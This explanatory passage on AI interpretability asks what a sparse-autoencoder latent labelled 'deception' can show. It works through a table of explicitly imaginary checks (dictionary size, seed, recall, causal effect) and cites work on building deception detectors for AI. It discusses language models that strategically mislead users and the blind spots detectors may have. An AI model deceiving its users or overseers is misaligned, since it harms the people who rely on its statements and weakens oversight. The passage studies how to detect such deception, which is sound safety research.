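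Other features may correspond to a whole proposition, such as that some code is unsafe, or to an attitude, such as uncertainty. Chalmers points out that these differences matter for safety. A log of active concepts might contain "kill" and "humans" whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model that represents a war may believe one has started or have the goal of starting one.

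A latent labelled "deception" might therefore respond to text about deception, to false statements, or to the model's own attempts to mislead. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), a post that Smith co-wrote, explains why the model's attempts to mislead may have no latent of their own. Calling a model strategically deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and goals. In the simplest case, one internal variable would correspond to that description, as one direction seems to correspond to refusing a request. But deception might depend on several abilities, such as modelling what the user believes, or on different mechanisms for different phrasings.

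Deception might also have no separate location in a model. The post borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organised, and deception could likewise be the way a model's mechanisms are organised.

### What can one say about a "deception" latent?

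Suppose that a researcher finds a latent in a dictionary of 65,000 whose most strongly activating passages all describe people lying. The table gives imaginary results for four checks and the claim that each would support:

| Check | Imaginary result | What the researcher may say |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | The top passages all describe lying | The latent fires strongly on some passages about lying |
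| Dictionary size | It has a close match in dictionaries from 16,000 to 1 million latents, but the match in the largest fires on fewer texts | The direction does not depend on one dictionary size, but the range of texts does |
| Seed | It has a match in 9 of 10 retrained dictionaries | The latent is not an accident of one run |
| Recall | It fires on 60% of deceptive texts and 1% of honest ones, but never on fraudulent emails | The latent detects several kinds of deception, but not all |
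| Causal effect | Suppressing it makes the model worse at predicting what a liar in a story will say, but does not change how often the model itself misleads users | The model uses this information to follow stories about deception |

Passing the checks on size and seed doesn't show that a latent's label is right, because training could reproduce the same mixture or the same gap every time. A latent that fails them could still be meaningful, since a real but rare feature might get a latent in only some runs, but the researcher would need other evidence to describe that latent as one of the model's standard units.

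The recall check shows how much we can infer when the latent does not activate. Suppose that one text in ten is deceptive and the latent activates on 60% of deceptive texts. If the latent is inactive, the chance of deception falls from 10% to about 4%. But absorption makes misses systematic. If the latent activated on almost no fraudulent emails, its inactivity on an email would leave the chance of deception at about 10%. The average recall of 60% would hide this, so the researcher should report recall separately for each kind of deception.

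A narrower latent might fire on the fraudulent emails instead. If adding that latent and a few others raised recall to 95%, the researcher could make the claim about the group of latents. The researcher could then train a probe on the same labelled texts to test whether the activations share a direction for deception across all of them, including the emails.

The recall check is the hardest of the four to carry out on real models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement isn't enough to show deception. A model trained always to say that the sky is green would not be strategically deceiving anyone, because it would say so whatever it believed about its listener. Researchers also can't assume that success on one kind of lie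 carries over to others. In a 2026 post on lie detection, Anthropic cites a benchmark on which detectors failed to generalise between types of lie.

The causal check also depends on which effect the researcher measures. If suppressing the latent changes the model's predictions about a fictional liar, this supports a claim about how the model understands stories. To call the latent a sign that the model itself is deceiving someone, the researcher would need to find cases where the model deceives someone and show that the latent is active in them and contributes to the deception.

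Before the checks, the researcher could write only that the latent fires on some passages about lying. With the results in the table, the researcher could write that the model represents deception in the texts it reads and uses this information to predict what characters say. The researcher could add that the latent fires on about 60% of texts that involve deception, but on no fraudulent emails. The results would not justify calling the latent the model's only concept of deception, or treating the latent's failure to fire as evidence that the model is honest.
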